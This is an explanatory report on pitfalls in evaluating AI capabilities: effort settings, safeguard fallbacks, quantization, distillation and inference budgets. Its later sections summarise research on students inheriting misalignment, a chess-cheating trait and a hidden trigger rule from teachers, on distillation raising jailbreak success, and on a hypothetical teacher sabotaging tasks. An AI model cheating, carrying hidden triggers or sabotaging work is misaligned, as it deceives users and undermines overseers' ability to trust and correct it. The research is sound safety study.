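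Epoch AI later tested the released Deep Think, in work that Google commissioned. Its report, *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, makes clear that this was not the gold-medal model. The released version scored 29% on the three lower tiers of FrontierMath and 10% on the hardest tier. It failed all ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 IMO. Without the warning about versions, a reader might easily take those failures as evidence about the gold-medal model.

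Google has kept the name Deep Think for newer systems. Google DeepMind (2026) reports scores of up to 90% on a benchmark of Olympiad-level proofs, depending on how much computing the model uses. The name "Gemini Deep Think" alone therefore doesn't identify which version was tested or how much computing it used.

### How limits on a product distort a test

A developer can also make a model perform worse in public without changing its weights, most visibly through effort settings. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 76.7% on a programming benchmark at low effort and 82% at medium. Versions of a model that share a name can differ much more. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5.2 scored 17% at the "xhigh" effort setting, while GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems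 that stumped every AI model*. If a report names the model only as "GPT-5.2", readers can't tell which version was tested.

Developers usually publish scores from favourable settings. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 for science and math* reports FrontierMath results at maximum effort, with a tool for running Python code. However, the highest setting isn't always the best. On tasks that the released o3 completed at both medium and high effort, ARC Prize found that high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic corrected its report to say that the model had done best at running a simulated vending-machine business on "high" effort, not "max". Testing several settings is safer than assuming that the top one gives the best results.

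Usage caps reduce the number of tasks and attempts that an evaluator can pay for or complete in the available time. When Epoch AI tested Deep Think, Google offered no API, the interface that lets software send requests automatically, so the researchers entered the problems by hand in the Gemini app. Suppose an account allows ten requests a day. One attempt at each of the 338 non-public FrontierMath problems would take 34 days, and ten attempts at each would take most of a year. An evaluator will probably settle for one attempt per problem and may miss abilities that the model shows only occasionally. If the developer updates the model during those 34 days, the score will combine results from two versions.

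Automatic routing has a similar effect within a single test. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 describes an "Auto" option in ChatGPT that chooses between a quick mode and a slower reasoning mode for each request, according to The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2*. If a service sends a share f of the tasks to a weaker model or mode, the result is:

blended score = (1 − f) × stronger model's score + f × weaker model's score

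Suppose a service splits tasks evenly between two models, and the stronger one solves 90% of the tasks it receives while the weaker one solves 50%. The blended score is 70%, which describes what a customer experiences but is neither model's own score. The score also depends on the routing, because a service that sends hard-looking tasks to the stronger model will score higher than one that routes at random.

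Lower numerical precision, or quantization, is harder to notice. A provider can store each weight in 8 or even 4 bits instead of the more usual 16. This reduces the memory needed for a model with 70 billion weights from 140 gigabytes to 70 or 35, and the chips have less data to read for every token. The rounding slightly changes the model's calculations, but a customer sees the same name and fluent answers, and the loss of accuracy may be too small for an ordinary benchmark to reveal.

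Some changes affect only certain subjects, and users may not be told about them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards covered requests for help developing leading AI models, such as designing training systems or AI chips. Other safeguards passed a request to an older model and told the user. Under this one, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made it less effective without telling the user, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the network's internal activity. Anthropic disclosed the practice in its 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and within two days Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026). It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, and that an invisible one could be narrower and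 ready sooner.

The safeguard affected only a small share of traffic, but it targeted requests for help with AI research, and whether a model can speed up that research is one of the main questions in testing for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on such requests in its first two days could have recorded a weak result with no sign that anything had interfered. Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily before redeploying them, so the date of a test matters for these models even after the correction.

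### Detecting a substitute from outside

Researchers have developed statistical methods for checking whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. Much of this work concerns companies that sell access to open-weight models, since they can save money by quietly serving a cheaper one. These methods can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a real substitution.

The simplest way to check whether a provider has substituted another model is to run a benchmark and compare the score with the published one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that this works when the substitute is clearly weaker, but is unreliable for a quantized copy of the same model, which scores almost the same as the original. Rate limits and budgets usually prevent an auditor from repeating the test often enough to measure such a small difference. A provider can also send only some requests to the substitute,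 which brings the average closer to the original score, or recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the real model. If the provider doesn't disclose its temperature (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token), a slightly low score could be due to that setting rather than a substitution.

Comparing text is more sensitive than comparing scores. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each reply from the interface against replies to the same prompt from a trusted copy of the model. If both are the same model, the interface's replies should be equally likely to fall at any rank. Too many at the top or bottom suggest a substitute. In all six tests, the method was better than two rival methods at detecting hidden instructions designed to disable a model's safeguards. It also beat them in three of four tests on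 quantized models. However, all three methods had detection rates near zero on 8-bit versions of the open-weight models Gemma and Mistral.

Honest providers also run the same model with different chips, software and settings, and these differences may trigger a false alarm in a sensitive test for substitution. To avoid this, *API-TAIL* (October 2026) first adjusts for temperature, which accounts for many of the legitimate differences. It then counts the replies that are still highly unusual for the advertised model and compares that count with those from a range of legitimate set-ups. The method met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest services tested, across two families of models. It also detected a provider that served a substitute for just 10% of requests, using a few hundred test requests that cost only cents. The false-alarm result is encouraging, but the sample is small.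 If the 26 services were a random selection, up to about 11% of all honest services could fail the standard, at 95% confidence.

These methods have limited use for the most capable models, because the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison and outsiders don't have the weights of Claude or GPT-6. Outsiders can save a model's replies and check later whether new ones look different, but this doesn't show what caused the change. Response speed can also provide a clue. ARC Prize found that o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o3, produced tokens faster at low effort than at medium or high. ARC Prize suspected a difference in how the model worked but could not identify one.

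### Fable 5 with and without its fallback

Because Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, they make it possible to measure how much safeguards alone can change a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5's classifiers triggered consistently across all its tests of cyber capabilities and passed the work to Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performed almost identically to that older model. The company therefore published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. It tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards off:

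| Test | Opus 4.8 (and so, approximately, Fable 5) | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Building a full working exploit from known crashes in the Firefox browser | 8.8% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: steps completed towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 40% | 78% |
| OSS-Fuzz: finding a flaw in open-source software and gaining at least some control over memory | 18.2% | 32.4% |
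| CyberGym: reproducing a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% |

An evaluator who tested only Fable 5 would have underestimated the success rate of its own weights by a factor of ten on the Firefox test, but by less than six percentage points on CyberGym. The gap is small on tasks the older model already does well and very large on tasks it can begin but only the newer model can finish. In the Firefox test, for example, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but rarely achieved a full exploit. One well-chosen test therefore isn't enough to estimate how much capability a fallback hides.

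The result also depends on how the evaluator reaches the model. Anthropic's apps switch to Opus 4.8 automatically and notify the user. The standard API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although developers can turn on the fallback. On the Firefox test, the same weights could therefore score close to zero with the API's default settings, about 8.8% with the fallback, and 88.4% as Mythos 5. The switch can also happen partway through a task. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 steps, so Fable 5 itself had done the early work.

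The fallback is a safety measure, not a way to save on inference. Anthropic launched both models at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and said it added the classifiers because of the risk of misuse. A customer who offered to pay more for Fable 5 would still have received Opus 4.8's answer to a hacking request. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, customers are still billed for rerouted requests.

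Independent testers had to decide how to score a model that sometimes falls back on another one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes "pure" evaluations, which are meant to measure Fable 5 without help from Opus 4.8, and "practical" ones, which include the refusals and fallbacks a customer would encounter. Nobody could independently test Mythos 5 in either way because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

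Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, included answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, when it scored Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the company's index of ten tests, with Opus 4.8 answering about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On the company's test of office work, Opus 4.8 took over for only 2% of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's own figure of less than 5% refers to sessions, each of which can contain many requests. For the later Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens. These figures don't show whether the fallback became more or less common, because they are percentages of different things (tasks, sessions and tokens).

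A known fallback rate lets readers calculate limits on the stronger model's own score. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, with a fallback rate of 9%. Assuming both figures describe the same run, Fable 5 answered 91% of the questions itself. If Opus 4.8, the fallback model, got all of its 9% wrong, Fable 5 was right on 53.3 ÷ 91, or about 59%, of the questions it answered. If Opus 4.8 got them all right, the figure is 44.3 ÷ 91, or about 49%. A ten-point range is tolerable for a general comparison, but in a cyber test, where the fallback model answers almost everything, the range covers nearly every possible score.

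An evaluator who tests a model with its safeguards off may not have the final model, and some safeguards may still be on. Britain's AISI tested the cyber capabilities of early checkpoints of Mythos 5 (versions saved during training), but tested the final launch version of Fable 5's safeguards. For some biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It expected this version's dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but did not compare them directly. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed and its cyber safeguards still in place.

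### What an evaluator should record

Most of these ambiguities disappear if the evaluator writes down the configuration at the time of the test. Artificial Analysis did much of this for Fable 5's office-work score in two sentences, which gave the effort setting, the fallback model and how often it took over. A fuller record would contain the following:

| Entry | What to record | Example of why it matters |
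|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model identifier, and whether it is a preview, an early checkpoint or the final release | The o3 preview and the released o3 had the same name |
| Date | The first and last day of testing | Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch |
| Access | The app, API or outside provider, and any automatic routing | Anthropic's app and API handled flagged requests differently |
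| Effort | The setting, and the number of tokens the model generated | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 17% and 31% on the same test |
| Attempts | The number per task, how the evaluator or system chose the final answer, and how many requests failed | The o3 preview used 6 or 1,024 attempts per task |
| Tools | Search, code execution, scaffold, and any hints or reference material | Google gave its Olympiad system a collection of solutions |
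| Safeguards | On or off for each subject, the fallback model and the share of tasks it answered | The same weights scored about 8.8% or 88.4% on the Firefox test |
| Benchmark | Its version, and whether the developer trained the model on any of its tasks | OpenAI trained the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks |

The record of a test should include the benchmark's version, because benchmarks change as well as models. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June 2026 and 62 in September. A revised index could explain the drop, but so could a change to the model or its fallback, and a reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which.

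Evaluators need the developer's help to fill in some of these entries. They usually can't see a closed model's numerical precision or any hidden instructions, and should record both as "unknown" so that later readers know the model may have performed below its full capability.

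## Judging what a distilled model reveals about its teacher

A full record shows which system an evaluator tested, but that system may be a distilled model whose teacher only the developer can use. How much the student's result reveals about the teacher depends on how the developer trained the student and on what the test measured, because students copy some abilities much better than others.

### How a student learns from a teacher

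A language model chooses each token by first assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that came next in a document. In distillation, it compares them with the probabilities the teacher assigned at the same point.

Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and only three words can follow:

| Next word | True answer | Teacher | Teacher at temperature 2 | Student before training |
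|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 100% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Sydney | 0% | 16% | 27% | 30% |
| Melbourne | 0% | 4% | 13% | 20% |

A student trained on the true answer learns only that Canberra is right, but one trained on the teacher's probabilities also learns that Sydney is four times as likely a mistake as Melbourne.

A developer can make the less likely words more prominent by raising the temperature, τ:

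softened probability = p^(1/τ) ÷ the sum of p^(1/τ) over all the words

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Many developers combine both kinds of training in one measure of error, or loss. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write it in this form:

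loss = (1 − α) × true-label error + α × divergence from the teacher

The true-label error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the correct word, here −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The divergence is the sum, over all the words, of the teacher's probability times ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability). At temperature 1, this is 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.16 × ln(0.16 ÷ 0.3) + 0.04 × ln(0.04 ÷ 0.2), or 0.21. If α is 0.5, the two parts count equally and the loss is 0.45. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's probabilities and the true label: 90% for Canberra, 8% for Sydney and 2% for Melbourne. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to such targets at every position in billions of tokens of text.

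This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders often can't get. They can instead train a student on text that the teacher generates, treating each word as the true answer. If the teacher completed the example sentence 100 times, about 80 of the completions would name Canberra, 16 Sydney and 4 Melbourne. A student could learn the same probabilities this way, but it would need far more text.

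In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token. Training then favours tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. This corrects mistakes that the student makes but that may never appear in the teacher's own text. A developer can use any of these methods on its own models, so its students may be closer copies of the teacher than those that outside researchers make from the teacher's text alone.

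### Turning inference cost into training cost

The teacher can be the same model with much more inference, rather than a larger model. In the training cycle of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, the teacher was the network with its search and the student was the network alone. Ord's essay for Forethought gives figures for the final gap between the two.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could learn nothing more from its own searches. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s, and the network alone played at about the level of a human professional. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. Anyone who tested only the version without search, which takes less compute to run, would have badly underestimated DeepMind's system.

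With a language model, a developer would let the model reason at length or make many attempts, keep the best answers, and train a new version to give those answers directly. In the earlier example, solving a hard task costs $100 for ten attempts, so collecting 100,000 solutions would have a one-time cost of $10 million. If the new model then solved such tasks for $1 each, a product handling a million a day would cost $1 million a day to run instead of $100 million. The saving would cover the cost of the solutions in under three hours.

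That calculation assumes that the new model solves the tasks as reliably as the old one did with ten attempts. In early 2025, Ord was unsure whether repeated cycles would work for language models, because progress might soon stall or each round might need a larger network. If they worked, a company could make its internal models much more capable without outsiders noticing.

### How closely students match their teachers

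Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues' *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) is the largest controlled study of the relationship between teacher and student. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured each model's average true-label error on new text. They could predict a student's error to within about 1% from its size, the amount of text it trained on and the teacher's error. The teacher's size had no further effect on the student's error for a given teacher error.

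Improving the teacher improves the student up to a point. Beyond that, the student can't imitate the teacher well enough to benefit, and further improvements in the teacher make the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. Because of it, a moderate teacher and a much stronger one can produce equally good students, so an outsider can't infer a single value for the teacher's capability from the student's score.

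Some of their students also had lower error than their teachers. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a good student had an excellent teacher. Distillation from a teacher with only 0.7 billion weights made a student 0.3% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 1.6% better on other text and 0.7% better on downstream tests.

A commercial example is Llama 4 Behemoth, a teacher that Meta announced in April 2025 but did not release. Meta published the weights of a smaller model, Llama 4 Maverick, which it said it had distilled from Behemoth, then still in training. Behemoth used 288 billion of its nearly two trillion weights for each token and Maverick used 17 billion of its 400 billion, so Behemoth needed about 17 times as much arithmetic per token. Yet the scores Meta published were close. Behemoth scored 73.7% and Maverick 69.8% on the GPQA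 Diamond science test, and they scored 49.4% and 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

Meta chose those tests, and outsiders could not run Behemoth to check the results or try longer tasks. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. An unreleased teacher therefore may not be far ahead of its student, and its developer may be withholding it mainly for reasons other than running cost.

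### Long tasks, rare facts and unfamiliar problems

Students often do much worse than their teachers on long tasks. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teachers on work that an AI agent does by typing commands into a computer. They collected 8,100 successful solutions from each teacher, all to the same tasks, and trained students with 8 billion and 32 billion weights on them. They then tested the students on a separate benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0:

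| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Ranking the teachers by their students' scores would have almost exactly reversed their true order, with the best teacher last and the worst first. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the teachers worked. DeepSeek-V3.2 often inspected a file before changing it, whereas Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to a solution. When the researchers hid DeepSeek's inspection steps during training, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Opus probably needed fewer checks because it could predict what it would find, and a student can't learn that ability from a record of commands. These students trained on a small amount of text, so a developer's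 own student could be much closer to its teacher.

Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If a teacher gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a student 99% of the time, they look nearly equal on a one-step test. On a task of 100 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time and the student only 37%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a student trained only on its teacher's successful work may not have learned to. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) explains that one early deviation can put the student in a situation that the teacher's examples don't cover, where it makes more errors.

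The teacher itself may cope well in such a situation. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested teachers at the points where an untrained student's choices differed most from theirs, and found that the teachers could still finish the task. But students that learned from the teacher's token scores ran out of turns in a third of the episodes in two simulated environments, and in more than half on a simulated shopping site.

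Students can also miss rare facts. A study by He and colleagues examined mid-training, a phase in which a model already trained on a very large amount of text is trained further on a smaller, selected collection. Their student had one billion weights and its teachers had up to 13 billion. Distillation improved the student's reasoning but slowed its learning of facts compared with ordinary training. When the facts are ranked by how certain one teacher was about them, the student had learned 67% of the top fifth by the start of mid-training, but only 5% of the bottom fifth.

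The combined loss explains why the remaining facts are hard to learn. If the teacher gives the correct word almost no probability and α is 0.5, the target for that word is about 50% instead of 100%. The loss then pushes a student that doesn't know the fact towards it only half as hard as ordinary training would, which is close to what He and colleagues measured. Later training narrowed or reversed the disadvantage for students of the larger teachers, so a finished product may not show it.

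In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a student memorised 0.07% of the passages in a collection of web text word for word, compared with 0.17% for a similar model trained without a teacher and 0.33% for the teacher. A teacher may still know an obscure detail that its student can't supply in a biology test.

How closely a student matches its teacher on unfamiliar problems depends heavily on whether both started as the same model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students only on short mathematics problems in English. Students that shared a base model with their teacher came close to its level on Chinese problems and on long problems that combined several shorter ones. A 7-billion-weight student whose teacher had a different base model barely improved on the long problems, even though that teacher was stronger.

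Other studies found narrower learning. Distilled models in *Probing to Refine* (2026) could often solve a problem but not its inverse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that training on a teacher's written reasoning can make a student worse. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that matching a teacher's score on one test doesn't establish that a student has the teacher's other abilities. Wang cites work on coding models in which students had similar ordinary accuracy to their teachers but lost up to 285% more performance under adversarial attack.

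### Why students can be less safe than their teachers

Distillation can weaken a model's refusals even when the teacher is safe and the training examples are meant to teach safety. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 prompts, in ten languages, designed to elicit harmful answers. They trained three smaller models on those replies and tested them on other harmful prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the prompts. After training, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma 2, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Meta's Llama 3, though the Llama 3 increase could be chance.

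One possible cause is that o1-mini often discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A small student might learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop. When Zhang and colleagues removed these borderline replies, the rate of unsafe answers fell for two of the models.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training on harmless material can also make models less safe, across several model families. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared distilled reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions. On a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. That comparison shows how much safety a student can lose in distillation, but it doesn't measure how safe the teacher was.

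Even when a student refuses, it may not do so in the same way as other models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that one distilled model's refusals depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning, while GPT-OSS-20B reached its decision more gradually. The paper suggests that the student may have copied the form of careful reasoning without all of its function.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

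In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can take on a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything else and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before. Students also became broadly misaligned after training on numbers or code from a misaligned teacher.

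The effect appears when both models start from the same weights. The trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses, and the weight changes that make the student copy those choices can also give it the trait. Cloud and colleagues found no sign that a preference for owls transferred from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base. This greatly limits what the experiments show about cheap products, because a student with fewer weights than its teacher can't start from the same ones. The effect is more relevant to the cycle that Ord describes, because a model trained to reproduce its own longer reasoning can start from the weights that produced it.

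Newer experiments extend subliminal learning to more complex traits, though the students acquired these traits only in part. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. In another test, the teacher cheated in every game of computer chess. After training only on the teacher's number sequences, the student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. In a third test, the teacher had a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The student followed the rule for 23.5% of such prompts and never answered in French when the name was male.

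In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how far these results apply. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by adding a small set of new weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. The effect also depended on the instructions that came before a question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions from its training, but in only 12.9% without them.

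Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment also passed to students through harmless prompts in on-policy distillation, where students never trained on the teacher's text. The transfer was stronger than with ordinary training on the teacher's answers. However, both this study and the one by Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so neither answers Nief and colleagues' objection. Subliminal learning occurs in the laboratory, but how much of it occurs when companies distil their products remains uncertain.

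Someone with access to the weights may be able to check. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train students on several sets of text from one teacher and look for the weight changes the students share. The method recovered the animal preferences from Cloud and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers didn't have to know in advance what to look for. An outside evaluator who can only send requests to a closed model can't use this method.

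### Which products developers identify as distilled

Developers vary in how much they disclose about the origins of their cheaper models. The Chinese company DeepSeek puts this information in the name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that learned from DeepSeek-R1. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini and Apple's AFM as families that include distilled models, but a family name doesn't identify each model's teacher. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described its mini and nano models as "smaller" and "faster" variants of its flagship models. That description doesn't show whether OpenAI distilled them or, if so, from which model. The paper proposes that developers disclose how their internal and public models are related.

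Outsiders can sometimes detect a teacher from its student's output. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that was right in 26 of 28 cases (92.9%) involving students of DeepSeek-R1, after calibration on other students of the same teacher. In a separate controlled test, the method was only 60.5% accurate for teachers it had not been calibrated on. The lower figure is more relevant to internal models, because an outside detector would not have been calibrated on them.

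Wang proposes that whoever distils a model should publish a "Distillation Loss Statement" listing which of the teacher's abilities they checked, which ones the student lost and why they accepted the losses. The most useful part for an evaluator would be a comparison of teacher and student on the same tests, which would be affordable because the teacher would have to run on only a few hundred tasks.

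### What a student's result allows an evaluator to infer

If a student can do a task, its teacher probably can too, so the student's performance gives a rough lower bound on the teacher's capability. The bound is only rough because students occasionally do better than their teachers, and a developer may have trained the student on other material. The student's performance is a firmer lower bound on what the developer can do, because the developer has both models.

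A student's failure doesn't show that its teacher would fail, and there is no standard way to calculate the teacher's score from the student's. Maverick's score on the science test was 95% of Behemoth's, while the larger student of Opus 4.6 reached 22% of its teacher's score on Terminal-Bench. An evaluator can expect a smaller gap on short tests of common skills than on long tasks, but can't tell how large either gap is without results from the teacher.

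Good behaviour by a student is weak evidence that its teacher is safe. Suppose a teacher sabotages 1% of its tasks and its student sabotages 0.25%. The student would get through 200 tests without sabotage 61% of the time, but the teacher would do so only 13% of the time. The student may also lack the skill to carry out a harmful plan that the teacher could manage. Later safety training can hide the problem too, because a developer could correct the student and leave the teacher unchanged. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples of almost any kind of task brought its misaligned answers close to zero.

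A student model's bad behaviour is a reason to test its teacher for the same behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the teacher shares it, as the unsafe students of o1-mini show. The case for testing is stronger if the behaviour is unusual, absent from the student's base model and present in other students of the same teacher.

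## Setting an evaluation budget and reading the result

A model's score depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use on each task. Britain's AISI measures a model's time horizon for hacking, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) puts the horizon of the strongest models at roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and at 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A reader who sees only the 2-hour figure would badly underestimate these models.

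Many published scores come without a stated budget. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, which found that well-known papers introducing tests for AI agents disclosed inference cost "in essentially no form". Without that information, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from a better system or from more spending.

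### Why cost goes on a logarithmic scale

Evaluators can avoid relying on a single budget by plotting the share of tasks solved against cost. Budgets range from a few cents to thousands of dollars per task, so most of these graphs have a logarithmic cost axis, on which every tenfold increase takes up the same width.

This scale also suits the way scores tend to grow. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. That pattern is a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

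score = a + b × log(budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. This 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, and the last takes 25 million for the same gain. If the token budget were plotted on a linear axis, the curve would seem to flatten early, and a reader might mistake this for the model's limit.

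The rise is steady partly because tasks differ in length. Across 78 of its own tasks and 211 from METR, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task needed thousands of tokens and an hour-long task needed millions. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete another group of longer tasks.

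*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, separates the extra compute that larger tasks need from the increasing amounts spent on small improvements at the same task. A person also costs more to employ on a longer job, so a model that needs more tokens for longer jobs may still be good value. A model that needs ten times as many tokens to do the same job slightly better is approaching its limit. The overall curve can look the same in both cases, so it helps to report which tasks the model solved at each budget.

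### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An evaluator can also spend more by letting the model start again from the beginning. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has 200 tasks and each attempt costs $5:

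| Attempts per task | Total cost | Tasks solved at least once, if p = 2% | Tasks solved at least once, if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | $10,000 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | $100,000 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | $1 million | Almost 100% | 63% |

A model that looks almost incapable in the $1,000 test solves most of the tasks in the $100,000 one. An evaluator who can check each answer as soon as the model produces it doesn't have to pay for all 100 attempts, because the model can stop at its first success. At p = 2%, it would make an average of about 43 attempts per task, which would cost roughly $43,000 in total. The average cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by p, here $5 ÷ 0.02, or $250.

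A handful of failures is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model with a 2% success rate has an 82% chance of failing ten times in a row. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%. At that rate, someone who made 20 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

All of this assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer. A hundred attempts at p = 2% produce about two correct answers and 98 wrong ones. If the answers are computer code, running them may be enough to find the correct ones, but a medical opinion or a plan for an experiment can be slow and expensive to check. A note on measuring capability by METR (2026) quotes work by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by a factor of 10,000. But where no automatic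 check existed, common ways of choosing one answer, such as a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured how much feedback helps models that can submit repeated answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission raised scores by 9.3 percentage points without feedback and by 25.2 when the models learned whether each answer was right. A real user with an expert question has no answer key, so the larger gain overstates what that user could achieve. An attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, so feedback is more realistic in a hacking test.

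Picking the best of many results can also reward luck. In another study, METR (2026) spent more than $10,000 on agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The best times recorded by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final versions. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, though smaller than their first results suggested.

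The formula also fails if an evaluator applies a model's average success rate to tasks of very different difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an average success rate of 50%, the formula predicts that six attempts would solve 98% of these tasks, but GPT-5 could have solved only about two-thirds. The calculation needs a separate p for each task, because an average usually makes repeated attempts look more useful than they are.

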